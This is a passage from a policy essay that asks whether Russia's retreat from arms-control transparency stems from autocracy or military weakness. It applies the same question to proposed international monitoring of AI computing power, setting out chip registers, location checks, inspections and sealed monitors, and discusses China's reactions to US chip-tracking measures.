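Ukraine used the Vienna Document in 2021 to ask why Russian troops were gathering near its border. Rosa Hernández (2023), in *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange*, reports that Russia refused to answer but let Swiss inspectors visit the Voronezh and Belgorod regions. In early 2022, shortly before it invaded, Russia stopped accepting inspections and blamed COVID-19. European Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023) reports that on 16 January 2023 Russia told the other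 members it would not supply that year's data on its armed forces. Its letter argued that the data would reach Ukraine and the Czech Republic, which had stopped fulfilling their own obligations towards Russia.

### Open Skies after the American exit

The United States announced its withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty in May 2020 and left that November, before Russia did. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021) lists the US complaints, which included Russian restrictions on flights over Moscow, over Kaliningrad and along the border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. Congress had tried to preserve the treaty by passing a law that required 120 days' notice before any such announcement, but the Trump administration did not wait, so even in a democracy the legislature failed to protect a transparency agreement.

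SIPRI reports that Russia then asked the remaining members to promise to allow flights over American bases on their territory and to keep photographs of Russia from the United States. Without the second promise, the United States could have kept receiving photographs of Russia from its allies, while Russia could no longer photograph American territory. Russia did not get the guarantees it wanted. It began its own withdrawal in January 2021 and left that December, after the Biden administration had decided not to rejoin.

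SIPRI points out that satellites often take pictures as good as or better than those from the treaty's aircraft. The United States and Russia both have satellites, so photographs were probably not the main issue for either government. The European members without satellites lost the most. Unequal access seems to have mattered more to Russia than photographs. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *The crash of open skies* notes that the treaty had always looked more useful to Washington than to Moscow, because NATO members flew over Russia more often than Russia flew over them.

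### From New START's suspension to its expiry

Russia and the United States paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, the United States announced that it planned to carry one out, and Russia refused. Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's commission that November, and on 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russian participation in the treaty (Bugos, 2023, *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*).

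The Russian government gave several reasons. It said that sanctions kept its inspectors from travelling to the United States, which the State Department denied. It also complained that it could not confirm that the United States had converted 56 submarine launchers and 41 bombers so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons. Above all, it objected to admitting American inspectors while their government was helping Ukraine, which had attacked Russian bomber bases.

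Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits and continue to announce missile launches under a 1988 agreement. The United States responded by withholding its own database, notifications and inspection visas. But in May 2023 it published the totals for its deployed forces, a small part of the data it was withholding from Russia. Russia published no equivalent figures.

That November Russia also revoked its ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty, saying that it was matching the United States, which had never ratified it. Russia kept its monitoring stations running, so other countries lost no data. The revocation was a political signal and is weak evidence about secrecy.

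New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that Putin had offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but that President Trump made no commitment and wanted China in any new treaty. Putin's offer would not have restored inspections.

### What Russia stopped publishing about its budget

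For two decades Russia published its military spending in surprising detail. *Defence Expenditures, Secrecy and State Programmes in the Russian Federal Budget* (Andermo and Kragh, 2024) explains that the Treasury released the total for each part of the budget and, separately, an itemised list that left out secret items. Anyone could find the secret amount by subtracting the itemised spending from the total. Calculated this way, the secret share of the "national defence" chapter rose from 45 per cent in 2011 to 70 per cent in 2016.

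After the invasion the government stopped publishing most of these figures. Cooper (2023) writes in *Russia's Military Expenditure During Its War Against Ukraine* that in the spring of 2022 the finance ministry began to release only total monthly revenue and spending. The Treasury ended its detailed reports, and the lower house of parliament closed the part of its website that held the documents accompanying the budget. In June 2023 another government site stopped reporting even the open spending by chapter.

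Researchers now have to work from incomplete data. The Gaidar Institute, an economic research centre in Moscow, estimates the share of federal spending that is secret. The Moscow Times (2026) reports its estimates as 21.7 per cent in 2016, 15.1 per cent in 2021 and 28.6 per cent in 2025. Part of the rise since 2021 reflects the war, because Russia is buying more weapons and most weapons spending was already secret. But the institute also found that the government had moved some social spending into the secret part of the budget.

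The secrecy is still far from complete. Cooper could calculate defence spending for 2022 because a Gaidar Institute economist had revealed its growth rate. SIPRI estimates that Russia planned to spend 15.5 trillion roubles on its military in 2025, or 7.2 per cent of its economic output.

### The retreat beside changes in regime and strength

The table lists the main steps alongside three rough measures. Freedom House, an American organisation, rates political rights and civil liberties from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free), and the table averages the two ratings. The number of NATO members is a crude measure of the conventional balance. The warhead figures for 2011 to 2023 are the latest that the two governments had exchanged under New START, and those for 2026 are outside estimates from Fox News' *No limits, no inspections*.

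| Date | Step | Freedom House rating | NATO members | Deployed strategic warheads, Russia and US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Signs Open Skies | 3.5 | 16 | Counted differently |
| 2007 | Suspends CFE Treaty | 5.5 | 26 | Counted differently |
| 2011 | New START takes effect | 5.5 | 28 | 1,537 and 1,800 |
| 2015 | Leaves CFE consultative group | 6 | 28 | 1,582 and 1,597 |
| 2021 | Leaves Open Skies | 6.5 | 30 | 1,458 and 1,389 |
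| February 2023 | Suspends New START | 6.5 | 30 | 1,549 and 1,420 |
| February 2026 | New START expires | 6.5 (for 2024) | 32 | About 1,700 each |

Nuclear weakness cannot explain Russia's suspension of New START. Parity may help a government accept inspection, but Russia had slightly more deployed warheads than the United States when it suspended the treaty, and fewer when the treaty took effect. The United States did have more deployed missiles and bombers on which it could load extra warheads. In *The New START Treaty* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik puts Russia's number at 527 in 2018, well below the limit of 700. But Russia was further behind on this measure in 2011, when it was admitting inspectors. Its forces had not become easier to destroy either, since it still had missiles on submarines and mobile launchers.

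### Autocracy

Russia became less democratic and more secretive, but not at the same rate. Freedom House already classed the country as "not free" at the end of 2004, yet Russia signed New START six years later and admitted American inspectors until the pandemic. Its budget became less secret between 2016 and 2021, according to the Gaidar Institute's figures, even though political repression was increasing.

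The regime explanation works better for facts the government wants to hide from Russians. In May 2015, while Russia was denying that its troops were fighting in eastern Ukraine, Putin made military deaths in peacetime "special operations" a state secret. The government may have moved social spending into the secret budget for a similar reason, since payments to the families of dead soldiers would help anyone estimate the losses. Ukraine could use that information too, but unlike most Russians, it has other ways to count Russian casualties.

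A closed political system may also affect how a state evades its commitments. Perkovich observes in *No Losers* that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements while the United States has withdrawn from them, and suggests that cheating is less risky for a government without rival parties or a free press. The doubtful troop numbers of 2017 fit this pattern, but the suspension of New START does not, because Putin announced it in a televised speech.

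### NATO's conventional superiority

Russia has good reason to feel weaker than NATO. The alliance has doubled its membership since 1992. In 2025 the United States alone spent $954 billion on its military, five times Russia's $190 billion, according to SIPRI figures in the Odessa Journal. Prices and wages are lower in Russia, so the real gap is smaller but still large.

This inferiority helps to explain why Russia rejected the CFE limits. It explains Russia's secrecy less convincingly, because Russia was even weaker in the 1990s, when it was most open. A defender of the weakness explanation can answer that what inspectors learn is dangerous only if they work for a likely enemy, and that Moscow did not see NATO as one in 1992. That answer is reasonable, but it attributes the secrecy mainly to hostility rather than weakness.

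Some of the secrecy also helped Russia as the stronger side. Its forces were far larger than Ukraine's in 2014 and 2021, and its refusal to explain their movements left Ukraine unsure whether Russia would attack. The weakness explanation covers states that hide in order to survive, so it does not account for a state that hides its preparations to invade a weaker neighbour.

### War and hostility

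The war in Ukraine explains the timing of Russia's largest steps away from transparency. Within a year of its full-scale invasion in February 2022, Russia refused New START inspections, closed its budget and withheld its Vienna Document data. Rosa Hernández reports that defence minister Sergei Shoigu said in August 2022 that, without trust, verification "becomes a source of intelligence information". Russia's bomber bases were in real danger, as Ukraine struck two in December 2022 and several in June 2025. Russia has used the bombers from these bases to fire cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities.

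By February 2023, according to Rosa Hernández's source, 50 of the Vienna Document's 57 members had supplied their data on time. Four more were late, and Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had not reported for years. Russia was the only other country missing, so Belarus, Azerbaijan and Turkmenistan must all have reported, though each is about as authoritarian as Russia or more so. Ukraine, which is much more democratic than Russia, reported late. Graef (2025) writes in *From crisis to strategy* that Ukraine has since stopped taking part in the exchange, so neither country at war now participates, though only Russia is an autocracy.

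NATO and EU governments have also cut back on military transparency. Graef notes that their policy of refusing "business as usual" with Moscow rules out military inspections in Russia and Belarus. Western inspectors might therefore not come even if Russia reopened its bases to them.

Wartime secrecy cannot explain Russia's steps away from transparency before 2022, unless it includes secrecy about preparing for war. It also does little to explain why Russia would withhold most of the New START data. Ukraine gains nothing from knowing how many warheads Russia keeps on missiles in Siberia, and American satellites already monitor the silos.

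### Bargaining leverage

Russia may have withheld that information because Washington wanted it. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* quotes a Russian foreign ministry statement from two weeks before the suspension, which said concessions on inspection would be "unjustified, untimely, and inappropriate" until the United States dropped its "hostile policy". Bugos quotes Heather Williams, an American arms control expert, who thought Russia had probably tried to use the treaty to make Washington stop supporting Ukraine. Suspending the treaty suited that purpose better than leaving it, because Russia could offer to resume its obligations.

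If this was the plan, it failed. American aid continued, and Russia still did not return. According to the Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future*, Washington proposed talks without preconditions in June 2023, and by late November Moscow had shown no sign of accepting. A government that wanted only a better bargain would probably have tested the offer.

Since the treaty expired, Moscow has sounded keener on talks. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two governments were holding no arms control dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making new proposals. By late September, Putin's spokesman was saying that negotiations should already have begun, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). Russia could show how much it still objects to being observed by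 saying whether it would readmit inspectors once the fighting in Ukraine stops. If it accepted limits but still refused inspectors after a lasting peace, neither the war nor its wish for leverage over Ukraine would be enough to explain the refusal.

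## What each explanation predicts about monitoring AI computing power

Russia's retreat is hard to interpret partly because nobody wrote down beforehand what each explanation predicted. There is still time to do so for compute monitoring, since no treaty yet requires states to account for their AI chips. The predictions depend on what each kind of check would reveal and on how far behind the weaker side is.

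### Four kinds of check

Most proposals for monitoring AI computing power combine a register of AI chips, remote checks on where the chips are, visits to data centres, and checks on what the chips have computed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight sets of proposals. Seven included a register of chip locations, and seven included on-site inspectors.

A register would record each chip's owner and location from the factory onwards. This is feasible for new chips because very few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Chips already sold are harder to register. Koopmanschap and Barten reported that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, but had identified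 the buildings housing only 15 per cent of them. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Outsiders would therefore struggle to disprove a false declaration.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check a chip's location without a visit. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip an empty message, and the chip uses a cryptographic identifier to prove that its reply is genuine. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer. Using several servers narrows the area, though only roughly. The weak point, according to *Mechanisms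 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is the chip's secret key, because anyone who extracts it can send valid replies from somewhere else.

Inspection visits need the least new technology. Inspectors count the chips in a data centre, compare the number with the declaration, and leave cameras to show whether anyone removes chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this method as deployable now but hard to scale, because it takes a lot of labour and inspectors cannot be at every site at once. A stricter draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require continuous checks at declared sites and make operators switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify.

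A count of chips shows how much computing a state could do, but not what it has done. Inspectors can tell from how enriched uranium is whether it is meant for a power station or a bomb, but Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, point out that computations leave no physical trace. One answer is to require operators to log what their chips have done and have the other side re-run a sample of the work in a data centre that both trust.

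A site running 10,000 chips for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm 95 per cent of its log, 360,000 chip-hours remain unexplained, far too few for a forbidden training run of 5 million chip-hours. But 20 such sites would have 7.2 million unexplained chip-hours, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Inspectors would therefore have to confirm more of each log, or cover nearly every site.

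Monitors attached to the equipment could support these accounts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers taps on the data passing between chips, and meters that record the chips' power use. It also considers whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage, which rely on people. States could probably evade the technical methods unless much more research is done. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

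### What else a rival would learn

| Check | What it shows | What else it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Register | How many declared chips a state has, and who owns them | Total capacity, reliance on foreign or smuggled chips, military buyers |
| Remote location check | That a chip is roughly where its owner says | Chips in countries where they should not be, but little about any one building |
| Visit and count | That the declared chips are present | Where the chips came from, how the site gets its power, who else uses the building |
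| Check on computations | That the chips did no forbidden work | Model designs, training data, military and intelligence uses |

For China, the origin of its chips may be the most damaging thing an inspection could reveal. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the American research institute Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's computing power. Trading in these chips is not a crime in China, but if an inspector could read their serial numbers, American investigators might trace each chip to the dealer who diverted it.

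Military use is sensitive for the same reason. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) describes a Georgetown University study of thousands of Chinese military procurement documents, some of which were requests for American-designed chips, including export-controlled ones. Proof that such chips were running in an army laboratory would strengthen the case in Washington for cutting off supplies.

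This makes information about compute easier for a rival to exploit than information about missiles. A government that finds out how its rival gets chips can refuse a licence or prosecute a middleman, whereas an attacker has to risk nuclear war to make use of a missile silo's location. On 16 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, the Trump administration moved to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access. If China fully declared the compute it rents, the US could use the declaration to find where to enforce that rule.

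Physical attack is a more remote danger, but inspectors would learn details about power lines and cooling systems that could help a saboteur. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* suggests that China could hide large clusters in places that already use a lot of electricity, such as aluminium smelters or industrial parks near big dams, but offers no evidence that it has. If it has, an honest declaration would reveal those sites.

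### How far behind China is

Analysts compare different chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents", dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent. The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, so the five American companies held roughly 14 million and all Chinese companies together roughly 1.1 million.

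The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, tries to include both and estimates 2.8 million, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The uncertainty varies widely by source of chips.

| Source of China's compute | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range | What an honest declaration would add |
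|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Little, because the sellers publish accounts |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Routes and buyers |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Factory output and real performance |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Data centres that Washington could put pressure on |

The United States would benefit most from disclosure of the figures in the two least certain rows. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the work China's AI companies do rather than the chips they buy, also comes to about 2.8 million. The match is encouraging, but the second estimate's author calls his method less precise than counting chips.

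The American lead is therefore about 13 to 1 if only legally bought and domestically made chips count, and about 5 to 1 on ChinaTalk's wider figure. Some of the compute China rents, however, belongs to the same American companies. CSIS, which counted chips without adjusting for their speed, projected a lead of about 3 to 1 for the end of 2025. China is well behind even at the smallest of these ratios. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025.

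The Chinese government publishes its own total for computing power, which it has never done for warheads. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) reports the figure for the end of June. One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second, but the announcement does not give the precision of those operations. An H100 performs at about a thousandth of an EFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the official total for the end of 2025 as 1,590 EFLOPS, which equals 1.6 million H100s if the operations are 16-bit and 0.8 million if they are 8-bit. ChinaTalk's three domestic rows add up to 1.8 million, so the official figure is either close to the outside estimate or less than half of it.

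According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's official trade statistics show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Smuggling could account for the difference, which means that China itself published data that may point to it.

### What weakness predicts for China

China is weak in compute in all three senses that apply to weapons. It has fewer chips, its supply is vulnerable to American decisions, and its own chips are slower. The weakness explanation predicts that China would resist any check that reveals where its chips come from, how well its factories perform or where its companies rent capacity. It also predicts that China would object much less to remote location checks on legally imported chips, because the United States already knows about those sales.

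A simple version of the weakness explanation also predicts that China would hide its total computing power, but China does not. Perhaps disclosing a total that mixes every kind of chip is harmless, or perhaps officials want credit for fast growth. Either way, having less computing power has not been enough to make China hide its total, so the case for the weakness explanation should rest on supply and quality.

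If weakness explains China's resistance, that resistance should ease as the gap in computing power closes. One testable threshold would be China having a third of the world's compute, up from about an eighth on ChinaTalk's figures, and making most of its own chips. The second condition matters because a country with plenty of chips still has reason to fear disclosure if its rival can cut off its supply.

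China is unlikely to meet that standard soon. Its official capacity grew by 146 per cent in the year to September 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), but OpenAI's quadrupled in 2025. The compute output of the Chinese company Huawei will be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's this year, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. The Chinese government's target, which China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) gives as 9,800 EFLOPS by the end of 2030, implies growth of about 40 per cent a year from June 2026. Chinese planners may expect to beat it. CSIS suspected that an earlier target, 300 EFLOPS by 2025, was a feint.

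Technical progress could also hide the effect of a closing gap. As developers learn to train powerful systems with fewer chips, an agreement has to cover smaller sites, which means more inspectors in more places. China might then refuse an agreement in 2032 when it would have accepted a less intrusive one in 2027, even if it had become stronger in the meantime. A fair comparison would have to use the same proposal in both years.

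The weaker side also has a reason to want an agreement. Suppose a treaty capped each country at 5 million H100-equivalents. The five American companies would have to switch off nearly two-thirds of their chips, while China could add more than two million. A freeze at present levels would instead preserve China's inferiority, as Chinese experts feared the nuclear test ban would. The weakness explanation therefore predicts that China would welcome an equal ceiling, oppose a freeze, and in both cases try to keep inspection light.

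### What the political system predicts for China

According to the regime explanation, China would resist foreign access to its data centres however many chips it had. The same buildings may hold police databases or the systems that censor the internet, and their staff may know who profited from a contract. None of this information would help an American attacker, but some of it could embarrass officials at home.

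If that is the worry, Chinese officials should dislike foreign people more than foreign instruments. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are among the methods closest to being ready, because they need no new technology. But they require a government to let its citizens tell outsiders what the state is doing, and not punish them afterwards. A sealed power meter requires neither. An interview and a meter could establish the same fact about a cluster, so a state that fears only its rival should care little which one negotiators choose.

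One-party rule would make some monitoring easier. The Chinese government already collects much of the information a register would need, so poor records would not be a convincing reason for China to refuse one. It announced nationwide monitoring of computing power at a conference in September, and a national platform tracks 1,129 facilities. The government can also order companies to admit inspectors.

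### The same predictions for other countries

Both explanations predict that the United States would be open about its capacity. It is far ahead, and much of the information is already public. Epoch AI, for example, estimated how many chips OpenAI has from the power capacity OpenAI disclosed for its data centres. But the American lead also lies in model designs, which checks on computation could expose. The United States refused inspections that might have revealed its biodefence work, and it would probably accept a chip count long before it let a foreign device monitor a training run. Neither explanation accounts well for a strong democracy with secrets to protect. Companies could also contest inspections in court, so a democracy may take longer to consent than the regime explanation assumes.

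The two explanations make different predictions about the Gulf. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are absolute monarchies that want to build large data centres with American chips. The regime explanation predicts that they would object to foreign inspectors. The weakness explanation predicts that they would hide sites from Iran but not from Washington, which protects them. However, they may not be free to refuse American inspections. *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (Rhodium Group, 2025) describes a rule that would have limited many countries, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, to chips equal to about 50,000 H100s each over three years. The Trump administration later withdrew the rule, but a supplier that can set such a cap can also demand inspections. Gulf consent to American monitoring would therefore be weak evidence about whether monarchies resist inspection,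 unless the Gulf states accepted more than the supplier required.

India is weaker than China and scores between China and the Western democracies on V-Dem's index. If weakness explains resistance to transparency, India's reaction should depend on who receives the information. It might let American officials check imported chips but refuse a system that reported to Beijing. India already exchanges lists of nuclear facilities with Pakistan, so a list of data centres that both sides promised not to attack would have a precedent. The regime explanation gives only a vague prediction for a country in the middle of the scale.

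Britain and France ought to be the best test, since they are democracies with little compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that all of Europe will have about 2 gigawatts of AI data centres by the end of 2026, roughly what OpenAI alone had a year earlier. The regime explanation predicts that both countries would consent to inspection early. The weakness explanation predicts that they would be reluctant, at least towards inspectors who might inform China. The forecast also projects that European capacity will reach almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, with 37 per cent of it in France. If that happens, France will have much more compute while presumably remaining a democracy, and its attitude to inspection could be compared before and after.

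### Sealed monitors and the trouble with trusting them

Engineers hope to make these choices easier by building monitors that report only whether a state is complying. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse describe a secure processor, sealed in an enclosure with each AI chip, that checks the chip's instructions and blocks forbidden ones. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the chip would permanently stop working. Changing the processor's rules would require approval from an agreed group of governments. Harack and colleagues propose a shared data centre that both sides could inspect, where each could test the other's records without reading them.

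Such devices would hide model designs and military uses well, but they would be worse at hiding capacity. If each monitor served 128 chips, anyone who knew how many monitors a country had installed could estimate how many chips it was running. Sealed hardware would therefore help a lot if a government mainly wanted to hide what its clusters are used for, but less if it wanted to hide how little computing power it has.

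Both sides must also believe that the device does what its designers claim. An American monitor in a Chinese data centre could contain a hidden transmitter or a switch that shuts the site down, and a Chinese one could be built to overlook violations. This fear already affects ordinary trade. The United States required Nvidia's H200 chips to be tested on American soil before they could be sold to China, and Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that Beijing worried about hidden vulnerabilities because the chips passed through the United States. By November, about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Distrust may not be the main cause of the delay, because China also wants its companies to buy domestic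 chips.

The usual remedy is to build the monitors jointly and let each side take some of them apart. If one side has tampered with 5 per cent of a large batch and the other inspects 60 at random, the chance of missing every bad one is about 5 per cent. If only one in 1,000 is bad, the chance of missing every one rises to 94 per cent, and a single bad monitor may be enough to spy on the most important site. A flaw in the shared design would be in every sample, but the testers might not recognise it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists comparing a finished chip with its published design, at the necessary scale, as a problem still to be solved.

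Monitors outside the AI chip avoid part of the difficulty. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that records a cluster's network traffic for later checking, so neither side would have to trust processors the other bought or made. A gateway could also be simpler than the chips it monitors, so more countries could build one. That would help China in particular, because as long as it depends on its rival for the best chips, any check built into those chips gives the rival control of the measurement.

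### Where compute differs from missiles

Companies own most AI chips and use them mainly for business. Epoch AI found that most of the world's compute probably does not go to the leading AI developers. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, compute is both widely used and hard to sort into civilian and military uses, the combination under which agreements have usually failed. A refusal to be monitored could therefore come from a cloud company protecting its customers, in a strong democracy as easily as in a weak dictatorship.

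Private ownership also leads to disclosure that the political system would not produce. ChinaTalk's estimates of Chinese chip output draw on company reports, and several of the manufacturers plan to sell shares to the public, which requires them to publish a prospectus. Investors may get these companies to disclose more than any foreign negotiator could. Under the regime explanation, private ownership is one of the institutions that produce openness, so China could become more transparent about compute than about missiles without any change in who governs it.

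American companies supply some of China's AI chips, whereas in the nuclear cases neither rival supplied the other's arsenal. These companies know what they sold to China, so secrecy about legal imports is pointless. But Nvidia said on 17 November that it was no longer shipping licensed H200 chips to China, though The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) quotes a researcher who says China had largely refused them already. As China buys fewer American chips, Washington knows less about China's computing power, and a Chinese declaration would reveal more.

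China could not answer an attack with a hidden computing cluster as it could with a hidden missile, so uncertainty about Chinese compute is less likely to make the United States cautious. It may instead make the United States assume the worst and tighten its controls, in which case secrecy would hurt China while giving it little of the protection that hidden missiles provide. If Chinese leaders see it this way, even the weakness explanation predicts less secrecy about compute than about warheads.

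### Observations that would separate the two

An observation helps us choose between the explanations only if they predict different outcomes. China's refusal of a full inspection tomorrow would not help, because both explanations predict it. The table assumes that relations are no worse at the second observation than at the first, and that no supplier is forcing the state to agree.

| Observation | Prediction if weakness is the cause | Prediction if the political system is the cause |
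|---|---|---|
| China reaches a third of the world's compute, mostly on its own chips, under the same government | It begins to accept inspections it used to refuse | It goes on refusing foreign access |
| Negotiators offer China a sealed monitor or staff interviews to establish the same fact | It has no strong preference | It accepts the monitor and refuses the interviews |
| Negotiators ask China for a list of its chips by origin, or for visits to sites it has already declared | It objects more to the list | It objects more to the visits |
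| Negotiators propose an equal ceiling or a freeze, with the same inspections | It supports the ceiling and opposes the freeze | It objects to the inspections in both cases |
| An international body that includes China asks to inspect British and French data centres | Both governments resist, and France resists less as its capacity grows | Both consent early, whatever their capacity |
| The United States asks a Gulf monarchy for access on which no chip sale depends | It consents, because the United States is not its rival | It refuses |
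| The American lead shrinks while American institutions stay the same | The United States discloses less | It discloses about as much as before |

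## How governments have responded to compute monitoring so far

As far as the public record shows, by early December 2026 neither the United States nor China had offered to open its data centres to the other in exchange for the same access. Governments have mostly responded to American efforts to track the chips that American companies sell. Those efforts support export controls and give information only to the US government, so a country could reject them and still sign a treaty that sent inspectors to both sides.

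### China's questions about the H20

Nvidia designed the H20, a less capable AI chip, to sell to China under American export rules. The Trump administration blocked those sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible "back doors", meaning hidden ways to reach or control a chip from outside. According to an Associated Press report, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025), the regulator cited unnamed American experts who had supposedly said that Nvidia had mature technology for locating its chips and switching them off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

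The regulator also cited a demand by American lawmakers for "tracking and location" features in exported chips, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. The lawmakers had introduced their bill only in May, and no one had found a tracker in the chips, so China was objecting to a proposal. By mid-August, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging a range of companies from using the H20. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that the guidance was strongest for government and national security work.

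If weakness explains the resistance, China should object little to a location check on legally sold chips, but strongly to a remote switch, which would let a rival disable part of China's computing power in a crisis. The regulator complained about both together, so we can't tell from its statement which worried it more. The regime explanation fits only if the regulator feared that data would leak out of Chinese institutions. It did say it wanted to protect users' data, but a location check would not copy any.

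Distrust of the supplier explains the episode at least as well. The United States banned new telecommunications equipment from Huawei and several other Chinese companies in 2022, and acted against Chinese-made cars and trucks in January 2025 (Zhang and Woo, 2025, *China Calls US a 'Surveillance Empire' on Chip-Shipment Tracking*). So a strong democracy was just as unwilling to rely on a rival's hardware. China also had a commercial reason to discourage H20 purchases, because it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. But its stricter advice for government work suggests that security was more than a pretext.

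### Trackers hidden in shipments

Reuters (2025) reported in August that American authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips to find out whether middlemen were diverting them to China. Xinhua, China's state news agency, responded with a commentary accusing the United States of having the "instincts of a surveillance empire". It warned that foreign customers would look elsewhere if they came to see American chips as Trojan horses. This warning was aimed at buyers in other countries as much as at Washington.

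In the commentary *America turns chip trade into a surveillance game*, Zeng (2025) also attacked the proposed American law, claiming that it could let someone disable a chip without the user's consent. This claim was misleading because, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft did not suggest mandatory kill switches and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. It also postponed more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down or collecting data on their use, until officials had studied them.

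China had a practical reason to object to the trackers, since smuggled chips may supply about a third of its computing power, according to Epoch AI's central estimate. This fits the weakness explanation if weakness includes dependence on a supply that a rival can cut off. But the trackers were secret and unilateral, and almost any government would publicly denounce them, even one willing to accept inspections by agreement. The commentary is therefore weak evidence of how China would respond if asked to consent to monitoring.

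### From surveillance to supply

In 2026 Chinese officials complained more about losing access to chips than about being watched. In July, after reports that the Senate would add three export control bills to the annual defence bill, the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. Its spokesman said the United States should stop politicising and weaponising trade (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One of the three bills, the Chip Security Act, would require trackers, but the spokesman did not mention tracking in the remarks Chow quotes.

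On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to American chips. Suppliers now need licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. They also need licences if they know that a data centre abroad will use their chips to provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports that existing data centres have 90 days to get approval, and that American companies operating in the five countries can be exempt if they report their shipments.

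China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

| Date | American measure | Who objected | Main objection |
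|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Alleged tracking and shutdown features in the H20 | Cyberspace regulator | Danger to users' security and data |
| August 2025 | Trackers hidden in shipments | Xinhua commentary | Surveillance |
| July 2026 | Three export control bills, including the Chip Security Act | Embassy in Washington | Damage to supply chains |
| November 2026 | Licences for five countries and for data centres serving Chinese companies | Foreign and commerce ministries | Coercion and harm to Chinese companies |

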